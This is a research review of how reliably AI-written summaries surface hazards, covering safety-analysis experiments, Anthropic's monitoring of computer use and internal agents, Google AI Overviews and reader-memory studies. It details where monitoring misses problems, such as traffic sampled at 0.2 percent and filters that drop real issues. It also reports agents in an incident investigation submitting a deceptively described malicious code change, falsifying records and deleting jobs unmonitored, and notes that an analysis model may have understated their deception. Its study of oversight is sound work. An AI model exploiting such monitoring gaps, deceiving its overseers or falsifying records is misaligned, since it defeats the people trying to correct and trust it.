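A model that has all the relevant facts must still recognize that together they create a hazard. In an early test, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT apply STPA to a car's automatic emergency brake and to a system that manages electricity demand. They compared the unsafe control actions it identified with those that human experts had published. In response to a single request, ChatGPT found some new ones but missed some of the experts'. When the researchers guided it through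 the stages one at a time, it found all of the experts' unsafe control actions and more.

ChatGPT did best when people reviewed each answer before asking the next question, so that result reflects their work as well as the model's. The published analyses may also have been in ChatGPT's training data. Spelling out STPA's required format in the prompt made a larger share of the answers correct, but a more general prompt produced about 1.5 more correct answers per command.

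Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. They judged 49 of the 50 loss scenarios correct and useful. In two earlier studies by other teams, about half or fewer of the models' answers were correct.

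The score for loss scenarios is less impressive than it looks. Of the 50 scenarios, 22 addressed hazards from unrelated systems, such as a satellite, which the researchers had included in the prompt. The five examples in the paper all start with a failure or error in a single part, such as a broken wing, and older methods already cover such failures. The reviewers judged only what the model had written, so the score doesn't measure how many hazards the model missed.

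To stop models from skipping steps, Tetteh and colleagues built a tool that creates four blank entries for every command, one for each way the command could be unsafe. The model must either fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. But the tool can't add a command that the model overlooked when it described the control structure. The results also still varied widely. On three systems, including a medical infusion pump, GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183.

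No safety engineers have scored the analyses, so it is unclear whether the longer lists contain more real hazards or just more text. Even counting the hazards two models have in common is difficult. A method that matched items by shared words found 43 to 61 percentage points less agreement than one that matched them by meaning.

The best comparison with experts comes from *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 3,000 cases from real safety analyses of cars that accelerate when they shouldn't. The cases differ in road, weather, speed and traffic, so the danger depends on how the fault interacts with its surroundings. Nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, usually identified who was at risk. But when a model judge compared their accounts of how each event would unfold with the experts' accounts, the best score was only 0.20 out of 1.

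The models often left out conditions that affect the danger, such as a bend or a slippery surface. Some of these omissions may not have been model errors. In one published example, the expert's answer mentions a downhill road, but the scenario as printed does not.

The models did worse at rating the danger. Engineers derive a safety level from how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how easily people could avoid the harm. The best model had an F1 score of 0.26, averaged over the levels, where 1 is perfect. Two engineers reviewing the experts' answers agreed on about 90 percent of them, although agreement is a different measure from F1.

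When asked to write out their reasoning, the models gave 41 percent of the cases that needed special safety measures a rating that required none, compared with 15 percent when they were not asked to. An overview that mentioned every hazard could therefore still mislead readers about which ones matter.

### Conflicts planted in separate documents

Each of these tests gave the model a description of one system or situation. No published experiment seems to have split an interaction hazard between documents and then checked whether an overview mentions it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, which used contradictions instead of hazards. They planted 73 contradictions in the document collections for 11 legal review tasks by changing a number in some places but not others. AI agents that had not been told about the changes then wrote reports on the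 problems they found.

Three setups had the same budget. In the first, a single agent did everything. In the second, a lead agent had to divide the documents among workers and write the report from what they sent back, without reading the documents itself, which is similar to hierarchical merging with one level. In the third, the lead agent could choose whether to delegate. The table gives the share of planted contradictions, averaged over three small models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5).

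| Stage | Single agent | Optional delegation | Required delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents read both numbers | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| The lead agent had both numbers | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| The report pointed out the contradiction | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

Requiring delegation turned up the most evidence, but most of it was lost when the workers reported back. The argument about compression would predict this loss, since a worker who has read only one of the numbers has no reason to think it is important.

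Required delegation did better than the single agent only when one worker happened to read both conflicting numbers. In those cases, it caught 34.2 percent of the contradictions, and the single agent caught 22.5 percent. When different workers read the two numbers, required delegation caught 10.0 percent and the single agent 18.9 percent. It therefore makes sense to give related documents to the same worker, but it is hard to know which documents are related when the hazard is unknown.

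The single agent read both numbers in half of the cases but reported the contradiction in only about a third of those, so compression wasn't the only problem. Interaction hazards might be harder to catch than contradictions, because two different figures for the same thing obviously conflict, while recognizing the danger from the shared circuit takes some reasoning. On the other hand, an agent might report a danger to the public even if it would leave out a small discrepancy as unimportant.

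Baker and colleagues tested their system on real contradictions, using 26 pairs of conflicting sections from one police department's policies. When the system received the two sections together, it recognized 88.5 percent of the conflicts. When it had to find the conflicts itself, it caught 61.5 percent. To find them, a cheap model compared every section of one document with a one-sentence version of each rule in another, and a more expensive model then checked the candidates.

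Searching for similar passages did worse, at 42 to 46 percent. For example, one rule banned narcotics officers from ever wearing a uniform off duty, and another required a uniform on extra-duty jobs, but neither was among the 20 passages most similar to the other. Interaction hazards may be even harder to find this way, because documents about a pump and an electrical circuit can share little wording.

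These figures could be too high. Models found and labeled the pairs in the test, and people checked only the disputed labels, so the test omits conflicts that no model noticed. Baker and colleagues designed the system to err toward flagging too many pairs, so reviewers have to sort through false alarms.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test could use several hundred documents about an invented system, so that no model could recognize the hazards from its training data. The researchers would plant 100 interaction hazards, each combining individually harmless facts from different documents. The builder would know some of the hazard types in advance but not others. Most hazards would involve two components, and some would involve three.

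Each hazardous system would also need a safe version for comparison. For the water plant, this would be a version in which the control unit has its own power supply. If the model warns about a power failure in its overviews of both versions, it hasn't detected the hazard. The share of safe versions that draw a warning would be the false alarm rate.

The researchers would then compare overviews made in a single pass, by hierarchical merging, and by merging with access to the original documents. Safety engineers would apply STPA to the same documents to provide a human baseline. Giving a model only the documents relevant to each hazard would show how many hazards it can recognize when it doesn't have to find the facts. With 100 hazards, a detection rate of 30 percent would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

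Saving every intermediate summary would show why the overview missed a hazard. If one of the facts was lost before the final merge, compression caused the omission, and keeping that field or returning to the sources might help. If all the facts reached the final merge, the model failed to connect them, and longer summaries would not help.

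## Observations of deployed monitoring, audit and investigation tools

That experiment has not been done yet, but companies and governments already use model-written summaries to look for problems in material that nobody has time to read. Evidence from these tools is more realistic than a laboratory test but harder to interpret, because usually nobody knows what a perfect overview would have contained.

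### Anthropic's summaries of computer use

In October 2024 Anthropic released a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer. Companies usually monitor for misuse with classifiers, which score how harmful each interaction looks. In February 2025, *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, explained why classifiers were not enough. Its main example is a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A request to click a button on a website might come from a click farm or from someone testing the site. A classifier that examines one request at a time can't tell which, because each click is harmless by itself and the harm comes from many clicks together.

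Anthropic's tool summarizes at two levels. A model first condenses each interaction, which can include hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into an "interaction summary" of a few hundred tokens. The summary follows a fixed structure covering what the user wanted, any real-world effects, and details such as the languages used. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a "usage summary" of the user's activities and any harm they might cause. The usage summary links to representative interactions so that a human reviewer can check its conclusions, and it assigns a level of harm to help the team decide what to review.

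Suppose a click farm sends 300 requests and each interaction summary is 300 tokens long. The summaries total 90,000 tokens, which fits easily into one context window. Nearly every summary would mention a click on an advertisement, because little else happened. The pattern survives compression because it is the main content of every summary, and grouping the summaries by user brings them together. Most interaction hazards have neither advantage. Even the click farm could escape notice if the summaries recorded only that the user "clicked a button" and not the button's purpose.

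Because the tool groups activity by user, it also can't connect activity spread over many accounts. Another Anthropic system, Clio, summarizes interactions from many users and clusters them to find broad patterns. Sumers and colleagues present Clio as a complement to hierarchical summarization, which examines individual users in depth.

The instructions for the summaries list known types of harm but also tell the model to flag anything else that is plainly harmful. The model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list didn't explicitly cover. This is encouraging for anyone looking for unanticipated hazards, although the danger in this case was easy to recognize.

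### What Anthropic tested and what it could not

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared interaction summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original interactions. They judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough for deciding whether the use was harmful, and 98 percent complete enough. Reviewers could answer "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No", and "Mostly" counted as accurate enough. A summary with minor errors could pass, so the 96 percent is not a faithfulness score in the sense used earlier.

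At these rates, a usage summary built from 300 interaction summaries would draw on about 12 that are not accurate enough and 6 that are not complete enough. These flaws would hardly affect the detection of a click farm, which leaves evidence in all the other summaries, but a single bad summary could hide a harmful act that happened only once. The reviewers also judged each summary against its own interaction, so they could not notice a missing detail that matters only in combination with other interactions.

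Sumers and colleagues did not run an equivalent test on usage summaries. They explain that the quality of these summaries is harder to measure because the summaries contain more abstract inferences. Instead, the team checked them in the course of its work. When reviewers agreed that a usage summary pointed to a possible violation, they read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. The team found the usage summaries highly reliable.

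The random sample is a useful addition because a model might cite only the interactions that support its conclusion. If a reviewer reads 20 of a user's 300 interactions, the sample has an 89 percent chance of including at least one example of something that occurs in a tenth of them, but only a 19 percent chance if it occurs in a hundredth.

But this procedure catches false alarms much better than missed abuse. If a usage summary made a click farm look like website testing, the reviewer would have no reason to open the original interactions. Sumers and colleagues also measured precision and recall for the harm levels against the reviewers' judgments, but abuse that no reviewer examined can't lower the recall.

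### Current use at Anthropic

By 2026 Anthropic was also using hierarchical summarization to monitor agents working inside the company. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report Anthropic published in August, quotes the company's description of the process. Models first check records of what the agents did. A second stage filters out common false positives and uses a hierarchical summarization tool to pick out the most concerning actions. Researchers then read about 50 of these records a week.

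The second stage cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, so 50 false alarms on the researchers' list would be more than 9,000 without it. But it also discards many real problems, including most of them in two cases. Since this stage both filters and summarizes, these losses can't all be attributed to the summaries.

How much the losses matter depends on whether they are random, as thezvi points out. Suppose the second stage keeps 40 percent of real problems. If the losses are random, an agent that misbehaves five times has a 92 percent chance of being reported to the researchers at least once. If the stage consistently drops one type of problem, the researchers will never learn about it, however often it happens.

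An overview also can't include what the monitors never read. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the same document on the security blog ai.rud.is, reports that monitoring covers all of the relevant output of the most common agent programs but 0.2 percent or less of some other traffic. According to the blog, the security incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2 percent. Separately, an unmonitored agent deleted a large number of computing jobs. People noticed the deletions, but Anthropic can't confirm whether they were a mistake because it has no monitoring record.

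Missing data can make an overview look reassuring. For eleven months, a setting turned off a safety filter for about 133 million exchanges between contractors and Anthropic's models. The setting also stopped the system from recording what the filter would have flagged, so a summary of the flags would have listed none. Anthropic could search for misuse later only because it had kept original conversations. The search flagged 62, and apart from deliberate tests, Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse among them. ai.rud.is also reports that Anthropic caught several attacks on its customers only by looking across many requests over time.

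Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending the company's monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents. But people may not look at the originals even when they have them. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, a 2026 commentary, describes a case in which the dashboard looked healthy and nobody opened the agents' notebook for three days. It argues that people who supervise long tasks increasingly check scores, passed tests and model-written summaries instead of the work itself.

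### Summaries for public officials

Public bodies have a similar problem with submissions and consultation responses. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's corporate regulator, held a trial in early 2024. ASIC told reporters that reading every submission to parliamentary inquiries was becoming too onerous (RNZ, 2024). It hired Amazon Web Services to run the month-long trial, according to a statement quoted by interest.co.nz.

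Meta's Llama2-70B summarized five submissions to an inquiry into audit and consultancy firms, and ten ASIC employees did the same task. According to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, the model was asked for mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, with page references and context. Reviewers scored the summaries without being told who had written them. The employees' summaries scored 81 percent and the model's 47 percent, Futurism reported.

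The reviewers found that the model's summaries often missed emphasis, nuance and context, and that some contained incorrect or irrelevant information. According to an article excerpted on jmason.ie (2024), they also thought the summaries might create extra work, because staff would have to check them against submissions that made the same points better and more concisely. Three of the five reviewers guessed that they were reading AI-written text, which may have influenced their scores.

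These scores are weak evidence about current models. Llama 2's context window held only about 4,000 tokens, so longer submissions would not have fit. The sample was only five submissions. The team also had limited time to improve its setup, according to iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work*. ASIC expected future models to do better, according to ACS's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial*. The concern about extra work still applies, because even if 95 percent of a summary's claims are correct, a careful reader has to check all of them unless something shows which 5 percent are wrong.

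A later evaluation of Microsoft's Copilot in the Australian government was more positive. The Digital Transformation Agency reported that participants estimated Copilot saved them around an hour when they summarized material, wrote a first draft or searched for information. These estimates are users' impressions and don't measure faithfulness or coverage. ASIC has continued to use AI, and its *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* lists identifying and summarizing patterns as part of its work on compliance and fraud.

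### Unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews, the model-written answers above many search results, reach more than two billion people. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. Each overview cites web pages, typically about eight. The researchers used another model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the cited pages.

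| Result | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | A cited page confirms that a director won an Oscar. |
| Vaguely supported | 4.4% | The overview gives an end time for this year's Oscars, but the page gives last year's. |
| Cited pages conflict | 1.4% | Two pages give different release years for a film. |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | The overview has a spacecraft orbiting the Moon, but the page describes a flyby. |
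| Not addressed | 7.0% | The overview names a ticket seller that no cited page mentions. |

The last three groups make up 11.0 percent of the claims. Xu and colleagues call the last group "omitted", but these claims are hallucinations in this report's terms. The study didn't measure how much important information the overviews left out.

An average overview contains about 13 claims. If unsupported claims were spread at random, 78 percent of overviews would contain at least one. The actual share is probably lower, because unsupported claims are likely to cluster in some overviews.

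Some of the unsupported claims may have had support that the researchers couldn't retrieve. They excluded pages on sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and those three account for almost 13 percent of all citations. A claim supported only by an excluded video would count as "not addressed". The 4.1 percent figure, which covers claims that the cited pages contradicted or disagreed about, is more reliable.

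The model may also have overstated the support for some claims. Two people checked 100 of its verdicts, 20 from each group. After settling their disagreements, they agreed with 98 and found that the model had overstated the support in the other two. Twenty verdicts is a small sample for "clearly supported", the group that contains most of the claims. If 3 percent of those claims were unsupported, the overall rate of unsupported claims would rise from 11.0 to about 13.5 percent.

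Better sources would probably not make the search overviews more accurate. The overviews cited sites with higher credibility ratings than those on the first page of ordinary results, but Xu and colleagues found that source quality and claim accuracy were largely independent. About half of the searches were about sports, so accuracy could differ for other subjects. An overview of a whole system might also be less accurate than these search overviews, since it has to combine thousands of documents instead of about eight.

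### Reconstructing an incident from 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behavior, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and how they produced their overview.

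The material consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Assuming an average of two million tokens, the transcripts would fill 2,600 context windows of a million tokens each, and one person reading full-time would need about 65 years to read them.

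The researchers therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free, or roughly $300 per transcript. The main procedure had three steps:

1. For each of twelve types of behavior, such as deceiving people or helping other agents, the model searched every transcript. It listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
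2. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, returned to the transcripts where necessary, and wrote up its conclusions.
3. The researchers read these reports and checked selected passages against the transcripts.

This resembles hierarchical merging, except that the agents could go back to the original text. The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* explains step by step how to use the institute's open-source tool for similar work.

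The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which soon became too long to read properly. It was often hard to understand and didn't always highlight the most important findings. For three of the twelve searches, the researchers didn't have time during their final visit to read and use much of it.

### Errors in the analysis

In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to someone else's code with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's report did not clearly state that the action was malicious and deceptive, which was the most important fact about the episode, and the researchers considered the report substantially misleading. When they asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the original report might have made the behavior sound too concerning. The researchers found no specific evidence that either agent had understated the deception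 on purpose.

This error would be hard to catch by checking individual claims, because each statement about what happened could be accurate. A second model made the account more charitable instead of correcting it.

Other errors were more ordinary. An analysis agent preparing an early chart missed a large amount of data, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers themselves thought a recurring term was the name of a project phase until they learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

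The results also depended on what the researchers asked the model to find. An early search for deception missed falsified records in some transcripts. The researchers discovered these in follow-up work and added a search for falsification, which led them to at least 96 affected transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. That search also missed some cases, so the true number is probably higher. An open-ended search for anything interesting found real conflicts between agents, but many of its claims didn't hold up.

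Faithfulness scores can't detect falsified records, because a summary of falsified records still matches its source. All the falsifications the researchers found were small and obvious tests. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but can't rule them out.

### Checks on the evidence

The most valuable check tested whether the transcripts covered the whole incident. The researchers drew 100 messages at random and had an analysis agent look for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. During the second visit, when they had only about 285 transcripts, this check suggested that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI repeated it on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity, and then provided a much larger set.

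With the full set of about 1,300 transcripts, the analysis agent found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for six more. The researchers concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the message board's activity. Because some transcripts had gaps or ended early, they estimated that the records covered slightly over 90 percent of the activity. Without this test, even a faithful overview of the 285 transcripts could have misrepresented the incident.

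The order of events needed a separate check because the transcripts had no times for individual actions. The researchers estimated these times from moments when an agent had happened to learn the time. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated them from the others. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 percent were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. This test is easier than estimating times in long gaps, because known times tend to occur close together. OpenAI also supplied the correct times for 20 actions, and the estimates for those were accurate to within a few minutes.

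Neither check shows whether the overview interprets the events correctly. The researchers read many messages and parts of many transcripts, including some chosen at random, but short passages were often hard to understand without a lot of context.

### Doubts that remained

Wijk and colleagues expect the analysis to contain other errors they haven't caught. They also worry about bias, because GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically repeated an agent's own view of its actions. Its reports may therefore make the agents seem less deceptive, more impressive or better coordinated than they were.

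The model might also have misled the researchers deliberately. About 5 percent of the agents in the incident were running on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly reporting on its own behavior. The researchers didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have.

Readers outside OpenAI can't check much of this. The transcripts are private, and OpenAI allowed the researchers to publish only 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, but the researchers say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

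The researchers believe that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors and written more useful reports, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. As a compromise, people could read a few randomly chosen transcripts in full and compare them with the analysis agents' reports. Reading ten transcripts of two million tokens each would take about 1,000 hours, which is a lot but far more manageable than 65 years.

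## Experiments on what readers take from a summary

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in could compare the model's reports with the transcripts. But many people who read a system overview will read nothing else about the system, so the overview's value depends on what they understand and remember afterwards. Most of the evidence comes from people reading other kinds of text, such as accounts of a short video, answers to web searches and summaries of product reviews.

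### Wrong details in a summary of a short video

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested how well models summarize a simple event, then how an error in a summary affects people who saw the event themselves. They used two 25-second animated videos in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. The only important difference is that one video shows a stop sign and the other a yield sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarized each video five times, with instructions to be factual and neutral and to write at least 300 words.

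Nineteen of the 20 summaries didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out 51.6 percent of the details the researchers had listed as central, and 60 percent of the summaries added something that wasn't in the video, such as an extra vehicle. Twenty summaries of two nearly identical videos are too few to estimate how often models make such errors. The errors may also have come from misinterpreting the video rather than from summarizing it badly, in which case they would matter less for an overview built from text.

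For the memory experiment, Sim and colleagues recruited US adults online and analyzed the answers of 328. Each person watched one of the videos and read a summary of it 24 to 48 hours later. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) explains that the researchers, not a model, introduced the errors in the misleading summaries. They edited AI-written text so that people who had seen a stop sign read about a yield sign, or the reverse. They told some participants that AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. Everyone then answered 12 two-choice questions about the video.

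The table shows how many people identified the sign correctly. The breakdown by label comes from Khusainov (2026), in the Russian-language *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях*.

| Summary | Correct about the sign |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 83.6% |
| Misleading | 44.8% |
| Misleading, labeled as written by AI | 46.3% |
| Misleading, labeled as written by a person | 43.4% |

Participants remembered the rest of the video well, averaging 91.4 percent on the other 11 questions. Everyone read a summary, so the 39-point gap combines the harm from a wrong summary with any help from a right one. The experiment also can't distinguish people whose memory changed from people who never noticed the sign and relied on the summary. The difference hardly matters for someone using an overview, because both groups end up with the wrong fact.

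Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) goes too far in concluding that knowing about the AI author gave readers no protection. If the groups were about equal in size, each label had only about 80 misled readers, so the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of ten points. Its results still make it unlikely that a label alone would solve the problem.

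The underlying effect is well established. SmarterArticles describes a 1978 series of experiments by Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues, in which 1,242 people saw slides of a similar accident and some later received false information about the sign. The false information impaired memory more when people received it just before the memory test than when they received it right after the slides. Sim and colleagues also presented the summary just before the test, so their effect may be larger than it would have been with a delay.

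An MIT Media Lab experiment found much less harm from written summaries. Its 180 participants read only news articles, read AI summaries, or discussed the content with a chatbot, and some of the summaries and chatbots gave false information. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, the misleading summaries raised the number of false memories only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. *Slip through the chat* reports that the misleading chatbot made false memories about 2.9 times as likely as reading the article alone did. With about 36 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the summaries. Participants could also answer "unsure", while those in the video experiment had to choose one of two signs.

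It is unclear how far the video result applies to technical overviews. An engineer who has maintained a backup pump for years is less likely to misremember how it starts than someone who briefly saw a road sign once. The engineer can also check the pump's document, while the participants couldn't watch the video again. The result is more relevant to a reviewer who skims 50 audit notices on Monday and approves a summary of them on Wednesday. Organizations often rely on such a reviewer to catch the model's mistakes, but Sim and colleagues warn that the mistakes may instead change the reviewer's memory.

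### Whether readers notice what is missing

The planted error changed a detail rather than omitting one, although omissions were the most common fault in the models' own summaries. On one question about a fact that the summaries left out, 96.6 percent of participants correctly remembered that the accident happened in daylight. Leaving out a fact may therefore do little harm to people who already know it, at least when it is this easy to remember.

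People who haven't seen the source can't rely on their memory of it. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of research, describes a 2025 experiment by Etkin and colleagues in which skilled readers understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original. Etkin and colleagues suggest that the summaries often left out details needed for good comprehension. The result doesn't show whether the readers realized that anything was missing.

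### Learning from a summary or from the sources

*Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on depth of learning. In seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total, people learned about a topic from a model's summary or from ordinary web links, then wrote advice about it for someone else. Those who used summaries reported shallower knowledge and felt less invested in their advice. Their advice was also sparser and less original, and recipients were less likely to adopt it.

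Melumad and Yun tested whether people give worse advice after reading a summary simply because it contains less information. They gave people the same search results either as links or as a summary, as PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* describes, and those who read the summary still gave worse advice. They also spent less time learning. Working through separate pages takes effort, and people may learn more because they have to connect the pages themselves.

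Some of these measures are weak evidence about understanding. Longer and more original advice isn't necessarily more correct, and reported depth partly reflects how people feel. The participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, so an engineer responsible for a real system might read a summary more carefully than the participants did. Even if a reader learns somewhat less from a summary, the time saved may be worth it.

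A smaller experiment, in *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025), used topics closer to those of a system overview. Twenty students studied how the internet and the power grid work, using a language model for one and a search tool for the other. They had ten minutes for each activity and wrote an essay on each topic before and after studying it. The paper concludes that richer interactions with a model may not yet lead to better learning. With only 20 students, even a fairly large benefit would be hard to detect.

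### Evidence that model-written material helps

In one experiment with 193 people, those who read an AI-written summary of the Seattle General Strike answered more factual questions correctly than those who read a blog post about it. This suggests that a model's overview may be easier to learn from than one written by a person. The result doesn't conflict with the finding that people learn more deeply from separate sources, because the experiment compared two short accounts of an event.

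Research on teaching is more positive overall. According to *The calculator analogy*, four large meta-analyses published in 2025 link the use of language models to moderate or large gains in achievement and knowledge, with important caveats. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined 12 randomized trials of personalized learning aids, with 955 students. The aids raised test scores by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average student with an aid ahead of about 70 percent of students without one.

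That estimate is very uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.94, and the predicted range for a new trial runs from −0.81 to 1.88, so the next aid could make students do worse. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. A learning aid can also ask questions, correct mistakes and adapt to the student, which a fixed overview doesn't do.

People can also misjudge how much they have learned. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* cites an experiment in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more engagement with the material but scored lower on tests than students who used traditional methods. A reader's report that an overview was helpful is therefore poor evidence that they understood the system.

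### Whether readers follow source links

Source links protect readers from a wrong claim only if someone opens them. The rates below measure different things, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Setting | Links followed |
|---|---|
| Google results with an AI Overview | 1% of visits led to a click on a cited source |
| Answers from ChatGPT | about 12% clicked, about 22% hovered |
| ChatGPT with links, in Melumad and Yun's experiment | about 25% of people clicked at least one |

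The Google figure comes from *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which tracked people's ordinary browsing. Many of those searches probably had little at stake. The figures for ChatGPT answers come from *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026). In that study, ChatGPT's users checked references more than users of the other systems. Satisfaction was high even with systems whose references were less accurate. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports the last figure, from an experiment with roughly 800 people.

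Rates this low give a shared overview little protection against errors, even if many people read it. Suppose 12 percent of readers each open one link, chosen at random from 40. Among 100 readers, the chance that anyone checks a particular claim is only about one in four.

Summaries may cause people to read fewer sources, but this is less certain. In the Google data, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits with an AI Overview and 15 percent of visits without one. But Google may show overviews mainly for questions that need less reading. *Design AI-Generated Summaries for Online Video Platforms* avoids this problem with a randomized trial on a video platform. It found that informative summaries reduced video views because people used the summaries as a substitute.

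Over a longer period, by contrast, *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found that people visited more different websites each week after they began using language models, and that the increase lasted. Both findings could be true if people skip the sources of one answer but use the time they save to explore other subjects, so the increase doesn't show that people check answers more.

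Links can also make readers trust a claim more without good reason. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Citations increased trust even when they were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though they may have been more skeptical to begin with. Adding links without testing whether they support the claims could therefore make an overview more convincing without making it more accurate.

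Better citation design may help. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested citations that unfold within the answer to show the relevant excerpt. Readers can then expand the excerpt's own citations. In a laboratory study, people using this design revised AI-written claims substantially better than people using a tool for chatting with papers, with about the same effort. They also remembered evidence they had seen. Revising claims gave them a reason to look at the sources, though, and a manager skimming an overview might not bother. The design would still suit catching qualifiers that a summary dropped, since the missing condition would appear beside the claim.

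### Effects on decisions

Summaries can change what people decide as well as what they know. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes a University of California San Diego study in which 83.7 percent of people who read a model's summary of a product review said they would buy the product, compared with 52.3 percent of those who read the original. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* attributes the difference to the positive framing that models introduced. If a model made audit findings sound milder, officials might approve a system they would have rejected after reading the findings themselves.

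Readers may not notice how much a summary influences them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people judge products using Amazon's AI summaries and customers' reviews. Both affected their opinions, and negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones. Participants said they preferred the customers' reviews, but they often underestimated how much the AI summaries had swayed them. Asking readers whether an overview influenced their decision is therefore an unreliable way to measure its effect.

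### Readers of system overviews

Most of the evidence about system overviews themselves comes from people rating or checking them. Developers have rated generated architecture documents, and reviewers at Anthropic have traced usage summaries back to the interactions they cite. Neither evaluation measured whether a reader could predict what the system would do.

Large systems also require a different comparison, between an overview and the small sample of sources that someone has time to read. Melumad and Yun's participants could have read all the links, but hardly anyone could read 2,473 audit notices. In two hours, an official can read an overview and follow some of its links, or read perhaps 50 notices and know nothing about the rest. The overview could still be much better than that sample, even if it teaches less than the full set of sources.

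A fair experiment would give both groups the same amount of time and then ask questions about the system, such as whether the backup pump would start if the main pump's circuit failed. Readers should be allowed to answer that they need more information. Someone whose overview had omitted the condition about power could then get credit for noticing the gap, and a confident "yes" would count as an error. Some overviews should deliberately omit facts and others should change them, because the two faults may affect readers differently.
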